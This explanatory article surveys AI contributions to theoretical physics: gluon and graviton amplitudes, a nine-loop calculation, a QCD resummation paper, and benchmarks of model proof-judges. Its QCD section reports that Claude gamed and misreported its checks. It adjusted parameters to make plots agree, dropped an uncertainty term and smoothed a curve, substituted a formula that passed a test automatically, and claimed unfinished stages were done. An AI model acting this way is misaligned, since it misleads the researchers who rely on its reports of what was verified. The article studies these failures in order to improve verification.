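In textbooks, the amplitude with only one negative gluon is zero, by a counting argument. Each gluon contributes a polarization vector, and in every term of the amplitude this vector is multiplied by either another polarization vector or a momentum. The polarization vectors depend on an arbitrary reference that doesn't affect the amplitude. If only one gluon is negative, the reference can be chosen so that the product of any two polarization vectors is zero. A term can then be nonzero only if each of the n polarization vectors is multiplied by its own momentum. But the momenta come only from the vertices of a diagram, which supply at most n − 2 of them, so every term is zero.

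### The half-collinear exception

Gluon 1 is the one with negative helicity. The reference spinor that simplifies the argument puts ⟨1a⟩ in the denominator of the polarization vector of each positive-helicity gluon a. If ⟨1a⟩ = 0, the vector becomes infinite and the argument fails. Guevara and colleagues state that, by induction, the amplitude can be nonzero only where ⟨ij⟩ = 0 for every pair of gluons. They call this the half-collinear regime.

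In ordinary spacetime, [ij] would then also be zero, and the gluons would all be parallel. In Klein space, which has two dimensions of time and two of space, [ij] can remain nonzero. The new amplitudes therefore do not describe a collision that a detector could record, but they are of theoretical interest. For example, tree diagrams should reproduce a theory's classical solutions. Self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a restricted version of the theory of gluons, has a rich set of these solutions, but its tree diagrams had seemed to give almost no nonzero amplitudes. The new amplitudes may resolve this conflict.

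Theorists already knew that the three-gluon amplitude is nonzero under these conditions, and in a 2003 paper on twistor space, Edward Witten had discussed where single-minus amplitudes could be nonzero.

### From four cases to a general formula

In the half-collinear regime, two real numbers, a frequency ωᵢ and a direction yᵢ, describe the remaining momentum of gluon i. Let s(i, j) be the sign, +1 or −1, of ωᵢωⱼ(yᵢ − yⱼ). For a group of gluons, s uses the sum of their momenta. Because momentum is conserved, the sum of ωᵢ and the sum of ωᵢyᵢ over all the gluons must both be zero.

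Apart from standard factors, the amplitude A depends only on such signs. By hand, the physicists found

A(123) = s(1, 2)

A(1234) = ½[s(2, 3)s(4, 1) + s(1, 2)s(3, 4)].

The result for five gluons has 8 terms, and the one for six has 32. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro reduced these expressions to products in the special case where gluon 1 comes in and all the others go out, so that ω₁ is negative and the other frequencies are positive. For four gluons, the result is

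A(1234) = ½[s(1, 2) + s(2, 3)] · ½[s(3, 4) + s(4, 1)].

Five gluons give three factors of this kind and six give four. From this pattern the model conjectured that, for n gluons, A is the product of

½[s(m, m + 1) + s(1, 2 + … + m)]

over all m from 2 to n − 1. Each factor is −1, 0 or 1, and so is the amplitude.

Agreement in four cases doesn't prove a general formula. For example, adding (n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)(n − 6) to this one would leave the results for three to six gluons unchanged but add 24 to the result for seven. OpenAI then ran an internal model, a version of GPT-5.2 with additional software around it, for about 12 hours. The model arrived at the same formula and produced a proof. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the physicists spent a further week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

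### The recursion that settles the formula

The decisive check uses a recursion that Frits Berends and Walter Giele published in 1987. It calculates the contribution of an ordered list of gluons, starting from single gluons and working up to longer lists. For each way of cutting a list into two consecutive parts, a physicist multiplies the contributions of the two parts by each other and by a factor that depends on their momenta. The sum of these products, divided by the square of the total momentum, is the contribution of the whole list.

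This procedure is equivalent to adding up the Feynman diagrams. Each step depends only on shorter lists, so the recursion has only one solution for given starting values. A formula that satisfies the recursion for every n is therefore the amplitude. Checking the formula only up to n = 6 would have left the conjecture unproven.

In the half-collinear regime the total momentum squared is zero, so dividing by it needs care. Guevara and colleagues derive a version of the recursion that splits the outgoing gluons into consecutive blocks and adds up the contributions. Their proof then has three steps.

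1. Every block of two or more gluons contributes zero.
2. Only the division into single gluons remains, so the whole sum collapses to one product with n − 2 factors.
3. Each factor is a sign multiplied by either 1 or 0, which equals half the sum of two signs. This gives the conjectured formula.

The first step contains the main idea. At each cut in a block, compare the jump in y between the neighbouring gluons with the difference between the average y to the right of the cut and the average to the left, using the frequencies as weights. The block can contribute only if these two numbers have opposite signs at every cut. The paper rules this out with a "weighted-variance identity" that it does not write down. A suitable one is

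Σ ω(y − ȳ)² = Σ (Ω_L Ω_R / Ω) × jump × (right average − left average).

The left-hand sum runs over the gluons, and ȳ is their average direction. The right-hand sum runs over the cuts, and Ω_L, Ω_R and Ω are the total frequencies to the left of the cut, to its right and in the whole block. The left-hand side is positive unless all the directions are equal, so at least one cut must have a jump and a difference of the same sign. For three gluons with ω = 1 and y = 0, 1 and 5, the left-hand side is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, and the two cuts contribute 2 and 12.

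The paper gives an ordinary written proof, not code for a proof assistant, although OpenAI calls the model's argument a formal proof. The paper describes the proof's three steps as a sketch. A reader who doubts the formula would probably do best to check the derivation of the half-collinear recursion, because the proof starts from that recursion. The derivation uses Feynman's standard rule for handling division by zero momentum squared, and the paper mentions that other physicists have considered different rules in Klein space.

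The proof covers only the case where one gluon comes in and the others go out. Guevara and colleagues say they have a longer formula for the remaining cases and plan to publish it separately.

### What the other checks can detect

The paper lists five more properties that the amplitudes must have. Like anomaly matching in DualityCert, these are only necessary conditions.

- **Cyclicity.** The gluons are arranged around a circle, so the amplitude can't depend on where the list starts.
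- **Reflection.** Reversing the order multiplies the amplitude by (−1)ⁿ.
- **U(1) decoupling.** If a photon replaces one gluon, the tree amplitude is zero, because photons do not interact with gluons. Adding the amplitudes for every position of that gluon among the others must therefore give zero.
- **Kleiss–Kuijf relations.** These are further linear relations between different orderings.
- **Weinberg's soft theorem.** As the frequency of one gluon approaches zero, the amplitude must become the amplitude without that gluon, multiplied by a known factor.

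The checks overlap. For five gluons, the paper gives the Kleiss–Kuijf relation

A(12345) + A(12354) + A(12435) + A(14235) = 0.

Here gluon 4 takes every position among 1, 2, 3 and 5, so this example is itself a decoupling relation. Cyclicity does not test the short formula independently either, because the formula applies when gluon 1 is the incoming one, and the paper uses cyclicity to define the answer when a different gluon comes in.

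The decoupling test is easy to apply to the Parke–Taylor formula for four gluons. The numerator is the same in every ordering, so only the denominators matter. If each bracket ⟨ij⟩ is replaced by zᵢ − zⱼ, with z = 0, 1, 2 and 4 for the four gluons, the brackets for the ordering 1234 are −1, −1, −2 and 4. Their product is −8, which gives a reciprocal of −1/8. The other two orderings give 1/12 and 1/24, and the three results add up to zero, as the test requires.

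The table also shows the new single-minus formula and two altered versions of the Parke–Taylor formula. For the new formula, the outgoing gluons 2, 3 and 4 each have ω = 1, with y = 0, 1 and 5 respectively. Conservation of momentum then gives ω = −3 and y = 2 for gluon 1.

| Ordering | Parke–Taylor | Multiplied by 7 | Last bracket omitted | New formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | −1/8 | −7/8 | −1/2 | 1 |
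| 1342 | 1/12 | 7/12 | 1/12 | −1 |
| 1423 | 1/24 | 7/24 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |

The test rejects the formula with a missing bracket but accepts the one that is seven times too large. It would also accept any other power of ⟨rs⟩ in the numerator. Cyclicity, reflection and the Kleiss–Kuijf relations can't detect an overall factor either, because it would multiply every term equally. The recursion can detect it because each step multiplies the contributions of two parts. If every contribution were seven times too large, one side of the equation would gain a factor of 7 and the other a factor of 49.

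Even the textbook answer, zero for four or more gluons, passes the first four tests on the list, since zeros add up to zero. The soft theorem rejects it. It states that when gluon n becomes soft,

A(1…n) → ½[s(n − 1, n) + s(n, 1)] A(1…n − 1).

For n = 4, the right-hand side contains the three-gluon amplitude, which is not zero, so the four-gluon amplitude can't always be zero. The new formula satisfies this condition when gluon n is soft because its last factor is the same as the one in the theorem. But a formula that was wrong only when no gluon was soft would also satisfy the condition.

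Guevara and colleagues report that they verified by explicit calculation that the solution of the recursion has all five properties, with details to appear elsewhere. Although the formula already has a proof, these calculations are still useful because they could expose a mistake in the recursion or in its translation to the half-collinear regime. The proof assumes both are correct, so it can't expose such a mistake.

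### How much the models contributed

Physicists disagreed about how impressive the result was. Lupsasca, who works at OpenAI, told the Harvard Gazette that it was the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. His co-author Andrew Strominger was less certain that the physicists had needed the model, and thought they might have found a trick the next day or never. In comments that OpenAI published, Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the work journal-level research. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study said he had been curious about these processes for about fifteen years and had long thought that computers might automate the search for simple formulas.

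The 4gravitons blog post *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (2026) is more reserved. Its author, Matt von Hippel, used to work on amplitudes and helped mentor Guevara when Guevara was a master's student. He compares the models' contribution to a project that an unusually bright student might complete in several months. He thinks a student could simplify the expressions with ordinary algebra software and that the general formula is easy to guess from the simplified cases. He finds the proof more interesting because it begins with ideas from time-ordered perturbation theory, an older way of organizing such calculations that the paper's authors do not usually use.

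Anthropic (2026), a competitor of OpenAI, writes in a review of recent research that the main physical result is that the amplitude is nonzero, which people had found before they used the model. It adds that the short formula makes further calculations easier.

Outsiders cannot judge precisely how much of the gluon work the models did, because OpenAI did not publish the prompts or outputs. 4gravitons lists the missing details: the instructions to the internal model, whether it succeeded on its first attempt, how much the run cost, and whether a person told it to consider the case with one incoming gluon. The choice of that case matters a great deal, because the long expressions simplify there and the authors had not found a comparably short formula elsewhere. Anyone can check the proof without knowing where it came from, so the missing records do not weaken it, but they make it hard to predict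 how the same models would perform on another problem.

### The extension to gravitons

In March 2026 the same five authors published a similar result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of quantum gravity. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) explains that the usual argument, again based on there being too few momenta, fails in the same half-collinear regime.

The model did more of the work in extending the result to gravity. According to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro was given the gluon paper and asked to construct the corresponding amplitudes for gravity. It solved the problem with the directed matrix-tree theorem, which replaces a sum over all the trees connecting a set of points with a single determinant, and wrote a preliminary draft of the paper.

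This case is also better documented, because OpenAI (2026) published a transcript of the initial exchange, which fills 110 printed pages. It opens with an instruction to read the gluon paper and understand two of its appendices as precisely as possible, followed by the paper's full text. Those appendices contain the identity and the recursion used in the gluon proof, so the model started with a worked example of the method, and a person had shown it which parts were important.

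Gravitons have no colour, and therefore no colour orderings, so the tests based on cyclicity and U(1) decoupling have no direct counterpart. OpenAI reports that the authors verified the formulas analytically, checked known physical limits and found that the amplitudes respect an infinite-dimensional symmetry of classical gravity. Most of the time since the gluon result went into confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing, rather than finding the formulas.

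Later work has built on both results, and no correction appears to have been published by October 2026. *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (2026) extends the gluon formula to a supersymmetric theory. Miller (2026), in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, still describes single-minus tree amplitudes with more than three particles as zero in general, but adds in a footnote that recent work has shown them to be nonzero for a restricted set of momenta. Miller doesn't repeat the calculation there and was preparing another paper with Guevara at the time, so the footnote is not an independent check.

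### A nine-loop amplitude

In August 2026, von Hippel set AI companies a harder test in *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026). He asked for one of several large unsolved calculations, including the six-gluon amplitude at nine loops in N = 4 super Yang–Mills theory, a highly supersymmetric relative of the theory of gluons. Each additional loop makes the answer more precise and the calculation much larger. Dixon and Li's *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* (2026) gives eight loops as the record at that time.

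Two physicists at Anthropic gave the problem to Claude Fable 5.1, running in a system for scientific work. *Some HEP-TH News*, a post on Peter Woit's blog, quotes the one-sentence prompt, after which the physicists mainly told the model to keep going. Woit notes that Claude seems to have used known methods. ITHome's *Anthropic Claude 刷新物理学世界纪录* gives the most detailed account of the calculation, which took several days and two separate routes:

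- The direct route works on the amplitude itself. It starts with every function that the answer could contain, each with an unknown coefficient, and uses physical conditions to eliminate candidates until one is left.
- The indirect route applies the same method to a simpler quantity, called a form factor, and then converts the answer into the amplitude through a relation known as antipodal duality.

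This method, called the bootstrap, uses consistency conditions to find an answer as well as to test one. If the conditions are correct and the initial list contains the amplitude, then a candidate that is the only one to satisfy every condition must be the amplitude. The Parke–Taylor test above doesn't narrow the candidates to one, because any multiple of the formula also passes.

Symmetries and the duality reduced the indirect route's 1.85 million unknown coefficients to 76,000. Claude solved the equations exactly with whole numbers and repeated the calculation with different large primes. This can catch a result that holds only by accident for one prime, but not an equation that was wrong from the start. Computing the answer by two routes is a stronger check because a mistake in only the form factor or the duality would probably make the results differ. Both routes still use the bootstrap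 method, and the same model wrote their code.

Outside validation was therefore important, especially because a model's output can describe checks that were never run. On September 1, Anthropic sent the result to Lance Dixon, whose group had set the eight-loop record and had tools for testing candidate answers. He confirmed it two weeks later. His confirmation is independent of Claude but less independent of the methods Claude used, which Dixon and his collaborators had developed.

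A group led by Song He at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reached nine loops at about the same time. On September 17, the group released the symbols of the amplitude, which encode most of its structure, for two to nine loops. The researchers designed the overall calculation and used GPT-6 for some of the constraints. *Antipodal Self-Duality for Generalized Fishnets from Integrability* (2026) cites both this dataset and Claude's result. Because people organized one calculation and Claude organized the other, comparing the results term by term would test the programming more independently than a second run by Claude.

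Von Hippel, whom Anthropic paid to write about the result, had not seen the model's logs but found the account credible. In a follow-up post on his blog, 4gravitons, he puts the cost at roughly $1,000 and says the calculation was much easier than a famous open problem in mathematics, because earlier papers had worked out a clear recipe. The recipe also made the answer unusually easy to verify. He advised Anthropic to contact a specialist before attempting any of his other problems, partly to make sure someone had a plan for checking the result.

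## A QCD calculation in which the model reported its own checks

A model's report of how it checked its own calculation may be wrong. *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026) presents a QCD calculation for which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did the derivations, programming and writing. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised the work during the last two weeks of December 2025. In an account that Anthropic published in March 2026, he describes several occasions when Claude reported a successful check of something that was wrong.

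### The C-parameter and its shoulder

When an electron and a positron annihilate, they can produce quarks and gluons, which turn into sprays of particles called jets. The C-parameter describes the shape of such an event with one number between 0 and 1. For massless particles with total energy Q, it is

C = (3/Q²) Σ EᵢEⱼ sin²θᵢⱼ.

The sum runs over all pairs of particles, and θᵢⱼ is the angle between particles i and j. Two back-to-back particles have C = 0, and an event spread evenly in all directions has C = 1. For three particles, C is largest when they share the energy equally and fly apart at 120°. Each of the three pairs then contributes 3 × (1/9) × (3/4) = 1/4, so C = 3/4.

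The leading-order prediction includes only events with a quark, an antiquark and one gluon. It stays well above zero as C rises to 3/4, then drops abruptly to zero, because only events with a fourth particle can exceed 3/4. The next order includes those events, but its terms in ln c and ln² c, where c = (8/3)(C − 3/4), make it grow without limit as C falls towards 3/4. At C = 0.751, these terms are almost three times the leading-order value just below 3/4, so the approximation has broken down.

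Physicists call this point a Sudakov shoulder. Resummation smooths the curve by adding up the largest logarithms from every order. Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber did this for the leading logarithms in 1997. Schwartz wanted to include the next set as well.

### How Schwartz organized the work

Schwartz chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student that he was confident he could solve himself. The leading models all failed when he asked for the whole paper in one prompt. He then decided to guide Claude with text prompts alone. He didn't edit any files or paste in his own calculations, but he allowed himself to paste in work by GPT and Gemini.

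Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each drafted a plan, and Schwartz had the models merge the plans into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote a separate file for each task so it could look up earlier results. By the end of the third day, it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. The project took 110 drafts, 36 million tokens and more than 40 hours of computing on Schwartz's machine. Schwartz estimates he would have needed three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student.

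The plan included a comparison with EVENT2, an existing program that calculates the next-order distribution by simulation. The test subtracts the predicted logarithms from EVENT2's result. If their coefficients are right, the remainder approaches a finite value as c goes to zero; otherwise, a leftover logarithm makes it keep growing. EVENT2 doesn't depend on Claude's derivation, but Claude ran the program and wrote the comparison code.

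### Errors behind the agreement

By December 22 the draft looked professional and its plots matched expectations. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the underlying errors. For example, when he questioned a term containing ln 3, Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". Claude could fix most of these mistakes once he pointed them out. After a couple more days, Claude found no further errors when asked to double-check.

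Serious errors remained. Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band, which physicists obtain by varying several arbitrary energy scales and recording how much the prediction changes. Claude did not include the variation of the hard scale, which applies to the initial production of the three particles, because it made the band too wide. Claude then altered the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked just as Schwartz had hoped, but he describes it as faked. He concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

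The worst error was in the central formula, on which all the later results depended. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed the mistake at first and needed hours to confirm it. He then told Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles, and Claude did.

Another unsupported step concerned soft gluons, which have little energy. The draft asserted that a soft gluon of energy ω raises C in proportion to ω/Q. When Schwartz asked for a derivation from scratch, the answer turned out to depend on direction. In the final paper, the increase is

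(3ω/2Q) sin²ψ,

where ψ is the gluon's angle above the plane of the three jets. A gluon with 1% of the energy raises C from 0.750 to about 0.765 if it leaves at right angles to the plane, but has almost no effect if it stays in the plane.

A simple consistency condition would have shown that the increase in C can't be independent of the gluon's direction. C also equals 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁), where the three λs add up to 1 and describe how the momentum is spread along three perpendicular axes. In a flat event one λ is zero, so C = 3λ₁λ₂, which is at most 3/4. A gluon in the plane therefore can't push C past the shoulder at 3/4. Claude's new derivation still left a difficult integral, which GPT solved.

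Schwartz documents several smaller failures:

- Claude announced that it was ready for the second stage after 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. Schwartz pointed out that it had skipped half of them. After it crashed during the second stage, he restarted it and told it to do one task at a time.
- Documents that were supposed to verify the formulas contained coefficients that did not appear in the paper. Claude acknowledged this only when Schwartz challenged it.
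- While attempting a more precise version of the resummation, Claude replaced a formula with a simplified one that agreed with the expected limit automatically. Schwartz found this after hours of debugging.
- Formulas in the draft differed from Claude's own notes, and forgotten sections remained in the text. Schwartz had Claude compare the draft with the notes file by file, and then reorganize it section by section.
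- Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed some terms, including a leftover log(4π) from the standard procedure for removing infinities. Schwartz found these when he went through the calculations himself.

### Why one passing check was not enough

The final paper shows how an adjusted parameter can hide a wrong jet function. Its formula combines a hard function for the production of the three particles, a jet function for each jet and a soft function for low-energy gluons. The jet function depends only on the jet's mass for the related quantities physicists had treated earlier, but for the C-parameter it also depends on whether the jet splits within the plane of the event or out of it. The mass-only function is probably the part that Claude copied.

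Each function depends on an arbitrary scale μ, and the numbers γ_H, γ_J and γ_S describe part of that dependence for the hard function, the three jets together and the soft function. The prediction can't depend on μ, which requires

γ_H = γ_J + γ_S.

Earlier work had established the hard function, which gives γ_H = −28.12. The functions also determine the coefficient of ln c at the next order, −(γ_J + 2γ_S)/2, which has to match Catani and Webber's value of 7.83.

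The table applies both conditions to the correct functions and to a mass-only jet function combined with three possible values of γ_S. The wrong combinations are illustrative because Schwartz doesn't give the values from the faulty draft.

| Jet function | γ_J | γ_S | γ_J + γ_S (must be −28.12) | Coefficient of ln c (must be 7.83) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for the C-parameter | −40.57 | 12.45 | −28.12 | 7.83 |
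| Mass only | −15.67 | 12.45 | −3.22 | −4.62 |
| Mass only, γ_S adjusted to satisfy the first condition | −15.67 | −12.45 | −28.12 | 20.28 |
| Mass only, γ_S adjusted to satisfy the second condition | −15.67 | 0 | −15.67 | 7.83 |

If γ_S is free to change, a wrong jet function can satisfy either condition alone, but only the correct pair of values satisfies both. With γ_S = 0, a comparison with EVENT2 would show no leftover logarithm, and only the scale-dependence test would reveal the error.

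Claude could not identify which checks to make, so Schwartz led it through the standard ones, including independence of μ and agreement with the fixed-order result. Each check exposed errors in the equations or the code. Once Schwartz had named a check, Claude took about five minutes to do it. He would expect a student who didn't know how to do it to take two weeks.

### What the final paper establishes

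The paper derives a formula for the region just above the shoulder and calculates the new jet and soft functions to first order. The predicted logarithms match Catani and Webber's result, and they match EVENT2 separately for each of the three groups of terms into which the theory divides the calculation. The uncertainty band now includes varying the hard scale by a factor of two in each direction, and is about ±15–20% for C between 0.75 and 0.85. The predicted curve still has a small jump at C = 3/4, well within the band.

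EVENT2 stops at the next order, so it can't confirm the higher-order logarithms that resummation adds. It also doesn't test the constant that remains when the logarithms are removed, because the theory doesn't predict that constant and the paper takes it from EVENT2. Confidence in what EVENT2 can't test depends on the derivation and on Schwartz's validation of it. The paper doesn't compare its prediction with collider data, which are sparse near the shoulder, and it leaves out the effects of quarks and gluons turning into ordinary particles.

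The January 2026 version also still has a slip in its main text, which twice gives a geometric factor as 3 instead of 1 − cos 120° = 3/2. The calculation itself, in an appendix, uses the correct value, so the slip doesn't affect the result.

### When the author of a claim controls the check

If a model reports "verified" whether or not its claim is right, the report shouldn't change anyone's confidence in the claim. This can happen when an author controls any stage of the check. The author can choose a test that the claim passes automatically, as with Claude's simplified formula, change a parameter while running the test until the curves meet, or report a check that never took place. None of this requires an intent to deceive. A student who expects agreement may also stop looking for errors once it appears.

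Schwartz tried several remedies. Claude tended to stop after the first error, so he kept asking it to check again until it found nothing new. But when he pressed it for long enough, it gave the answer he seemed to want, so these replies were unreliable too. He also gave Claude standing instructions to show each calculation or write "I don't know", which helped only a little. GPT and Claude caught errors in each other's work. Agreement among GPT, Gemini and Claude was a good sign but didn't guarantee that a result was correct, as the leftover log(4π) showed.

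### An adversary, numerical tests and a ledger

*Theorist Toolbox* describes a more systematic way to separate the author of a claim from its verifier. Moran Koren, an economist at Ben-Gurion University, gave Claude Opus 4.8 an open problem in three different setups.

- In the single pass, Claude wrote a proof under strict rules, with no numerical tests and no second model.
- In the adversarial pair, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, tried to refute Claude's claims. Koren judged the objections, and simulations with random inputs tested some of the claims.
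- In the multi-agent project, separate agents searched the literature, wrote proofs and ran code. A reviewer agent could reject a result, and every gap in a proof had to be marked "unproven" and listed in a ledger.

The problem concerned university grades, which depend on a course's difficulty as well as the student's ability. Students can gain by choosing easy courses, and instructors can attract students by grading leniently. Koren asked for a system of payments that would remove these incentives.

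The adversarial pair caught three false claims. One was that the payments to instructors could always add up to zero. Let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of students who choose each of two instructors' courses, and let β measure how much instructors value enrolment. Each instructor's payment is −β ln s plus an amount h that depends only on the other instructor's grades. For the payments to cancel,

β(ln s₁ + ln s₂) = h₁ + h₂.

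Differentiating both sides once with respect to each instructor's average grade makes the right-hand side zero, because neither h depends on both grades. The left-hand side becomes 2βη²s₁s₂, where η measures how strongly students respond to grades. This is positive, so the payments can't always cancel.

Codex also found a small counterexample to a claim that one adjustment of the grades removes the incentive to choose easy courses in every sample. The adjustment removes it only on average. The third claim was that a certain property required a special construction, but the standard method already had that property, and a simulation supported this correction.

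In the multi-agent project, the reviewer rejected a scheme meant to reward honest grading. In a numerical test, an instructor who always gave the same report scored −1.130, while an honest one scored −1.348, so the scheme rewarded the wrong behaviour. The reviewer also found a counterexample to a claim that a stable outcome always exists, and the claim was kept only with an added condition. The ledger showed the remaining gaps, which made this output look the roughest of the three. The single pass produced the most polished output, with the least verification.

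None of the three arrangements produced the exact kind of mechanism Koren had requested, and such a mechanism may not exist. Codex raised false alarms, such as treating standard conventions as errors, and Koren alone decided which objections were genuine. He did not count the objections, so the paper gives no rate for errors caught or false alarms, and nobody knows how many errors all the checks missed. The arrangements also addressed different versions of the problem, so differences between their results may not come from the checking. Two produced the same central formula, but both used Claude Opus 4.8 and could share its mistakes. Koren describes the paper's mathematics as unverified.

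### How often model judges pass flawed proofs

*QEDBENCH* measures error rates for model judges, which Koren's single case could not provide. The benchmark has 272 proof problems from ten university subjects, at advanced undergraduate to early graduate level. Five models attempted each problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them, with two experts for each problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements. Seven models then graded the same proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allows minor gaps in the explanation.

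The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of the judges. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Judge | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Passed proofs that the experts also passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 73% |

A pass from Llama 4 Maverick is weak evidence, because it raises the probability that a proof is sound only from 68% to 73%. A pass from GPT-5.2 Pro raises it to 83%, so about one in six of the proofs it passes is still flawed. A judge's average strictness is a poor guide to its reliability. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate is closest to the experts' partly because the many flawed proofs it passes are offset by sound ones it rejects. It rejects 12.3% of sound proofs, the highest rate of the seven judges.

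The errors also depend on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were on average 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts, possibly because they penalized proofs for omitting routine steps that specialists leave out. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, although the correlation was weak. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

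Stricter written instructions made little difference. When GPT-5.2 Pro received a rubric that penalized using advanced theorems without deriving them, the correlation between its scores and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had graded with the more general rubric, so if the model had fully applied the stricter one, its scores would probably have differed more from theirs.

The results show that a better judge can halve the share of flawed proofs that pass. *QEDBENCH* also cites studies in which specially trained judges, or systems that grade in several steps, agreed closely with experts on olympiad-style problems. Other work it cites found that judges fail on problems they can't solve themselves, which would limit their use on new research. The seven judges predate the strongest models of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. In QFT-Bench, however, the experts agreed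 with Claude Opus 5 much less often about derivations than about final answers.

The evidence for using a judge from a different company is weaker. After allowing for the quality of the proofs and the strictness of each judge, *QEDBENCH* found almost no tendency for judges to favour models from their own family. The effect ranged from −0.014 to +0.033 on the scale from 0 to 1. This result doesn't cover a model that checks its own work mid-project, as Claude did for Schwartz. Schwartz and Koren both found real errors by using separate models, but neither asked the original model to refute the same claims. The benefit may therefore have come as much from the new instructions as from the different model.

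## Physics arguments in a proof assistant

A proof assistant replaces a judge's opinion with a mechanical check of a proof, but many results in theoretical physics have no proof. Physicists trust these results because several lines of argument agree with each other and with experiment. In *Axioms for physical reasoning* (2026), the Harvard physicist Michael Douglas shows how to put such an argument into Lean. A physicist writes each physical assumption as a precise statement, and Lean checks that the result follows from the assumptions. Douglas thinks this would help with AI-generated physics in particular. Software can catch a wrong step in algebra, but a model's typical mistake is to invent an assumption and present it as derived.

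Douglas's test case, published in July 2026, is the Seiberg–Witten solution. Physicists regard it as certain, although nobody can prove it from first principles.

### What the Seiberg–Witten solution says

Seiberg and Edward Witten published the solution in 1994 for a supersymmetric theory with gauge group SU(2), which has three gluons, their fermion partners and a scalar field. The theory has a continuous family of lowest-energy states, one for each value of a complex number u. In almost all states in this family, the scalar field gives two of the gluons a mass. The third stays massless and behaves like a photon, so at low energies the theory resembles electromagnetism, with a strength that depends on u.

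The solution gives this strength exactly, as a complex number τ(u). For each u, consider the equation

y² = (x² − u)² − Λ⁴,

where Λ is the energy scale at which the original force becomes strong. If x and y are complex, the solutions of this equation form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The number τ describes the shape of the torus. Two further numbers, a and a_D, are integrals around its two independent loops, and they determine masses. A particle with electric charge nₑ and magnetic charge nₘ has a mass of at least |nₑa + nₘa_D|. Particles with exactly this mass are called BPS states.

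The right-hand side of the equation is zero where x² equals u + Λ² or u − Λ², which normally gives four different values of x. At u = Λ² and u = −Λ², two of the four coincide and one loop of the torus shrinks to a point. The integral around that loop becomes zero, so a BPS particle becomes massless. At u = Λ² the particle is a magnetic monopole, and at u = −Λ² it is a dyon, which has both electric and magnetic charge.

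A proof from first principles would have to begin with a mathematical construction of the theory, including its interactions. Nobody has done this for such a theory in four dimensions, and Douglas compares the task to a sizable part of the Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory. The best independent confirmation faces the same obstacle. Nikita Nekrasov calculated the low-energy theory by adding up instantons, quantum effects that the usual expansion in the strength of the force misses. Mathematicians have proved that his sum reproduces the Seiberg–Witten result, but it is still an assumption that the sum describes the physical theory.

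Theories without interactions are much easier to formalize. *Formalization of QFT?*, a post on Woit's blog, describes a Lean formalization of a free scalar field, whose particles never affect each other. The formalization includes a proof that the theory satisfies a standard set of axioms.

### Hypotheses, axioms and consequences

Douglas divides the Seiberg–Witten argument into physical hypotheses, classical mathematics and the consequences that Lean derives from them. A dictionary in the code links each physical term to a mathematical object. For example, it links "coupling" to the shape τ of the torus. The eight physical hypotheses are listed here for SU(2).

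| Hypothesis | Content |
|---|---|
| H0, the basic data | The low-energy theory has one photon. Its data are a, a_D, τ and the possible electric and magnetic charges. |
| H1, special geometry | A single function F, the prepotential, determines the rest: a_D is its first derivative with respect to a, and τ its second. The imaginary part of τ is positive. |
| H2, singularities | The theory is singular at a value of u only if a charged BPS particle becomes massless there. |
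| H3, monodromy | When u moves once around such a point, a and a_D change by a rule that depends on the massless particle's charge. |
| H4, duality | Which charges count as electric is a matter of convention, and different choices describe the same theory. |
| H5, R-symmetry | A discrete symmetry remains, which replaces u with −u. |
| H6, weak coupling | F is a known expression plus a series of instanton corrections in powers of Λ⁴. |
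| H7, change of scale | Changing Λ rescales the theory. Rotating Λ in the complex plane without changing Λ⁴ alters only the convention in H4. |

The hypotheses aren't independent. Douglas expects that physicists could in principle derive all of them from supersymmetry and the choice of gauge group.

The main theorem establishes that the solution is unique apart from the convention in H4. Its proof uses a classical function λ, which is defined for complex numbers with a positive imaginary part and never takes the values 0 or 1. From precise versions of the hypotheses, Lean derives

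λ(τ(u)) = 2Λ²/(u + Λ²).

The right-hand side equals 1 at u = Λ², becomes infinite at u = −Λ² and approaches 0 as u grows. Since λ never takes any of these values, τ must be singular at exactly these places. Everywhere else the formula determines τ up to a group of transformations called Γ(2), which physically correspond to different choices of which charges to call electric. At u = 3Λ², for example, the right-hand side is 1/2, and both τ = i and τ = i + 2 satisfy the equation.

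The hypotheses also exclude plausible alternatives, such as 4Λ⁴/(u + Λ²)². This expression has the same values at the two singular points and also approaches 0 for large u, but it equals 1 at u = −3Λ² as well, which would require another singularity where the theory should have none.

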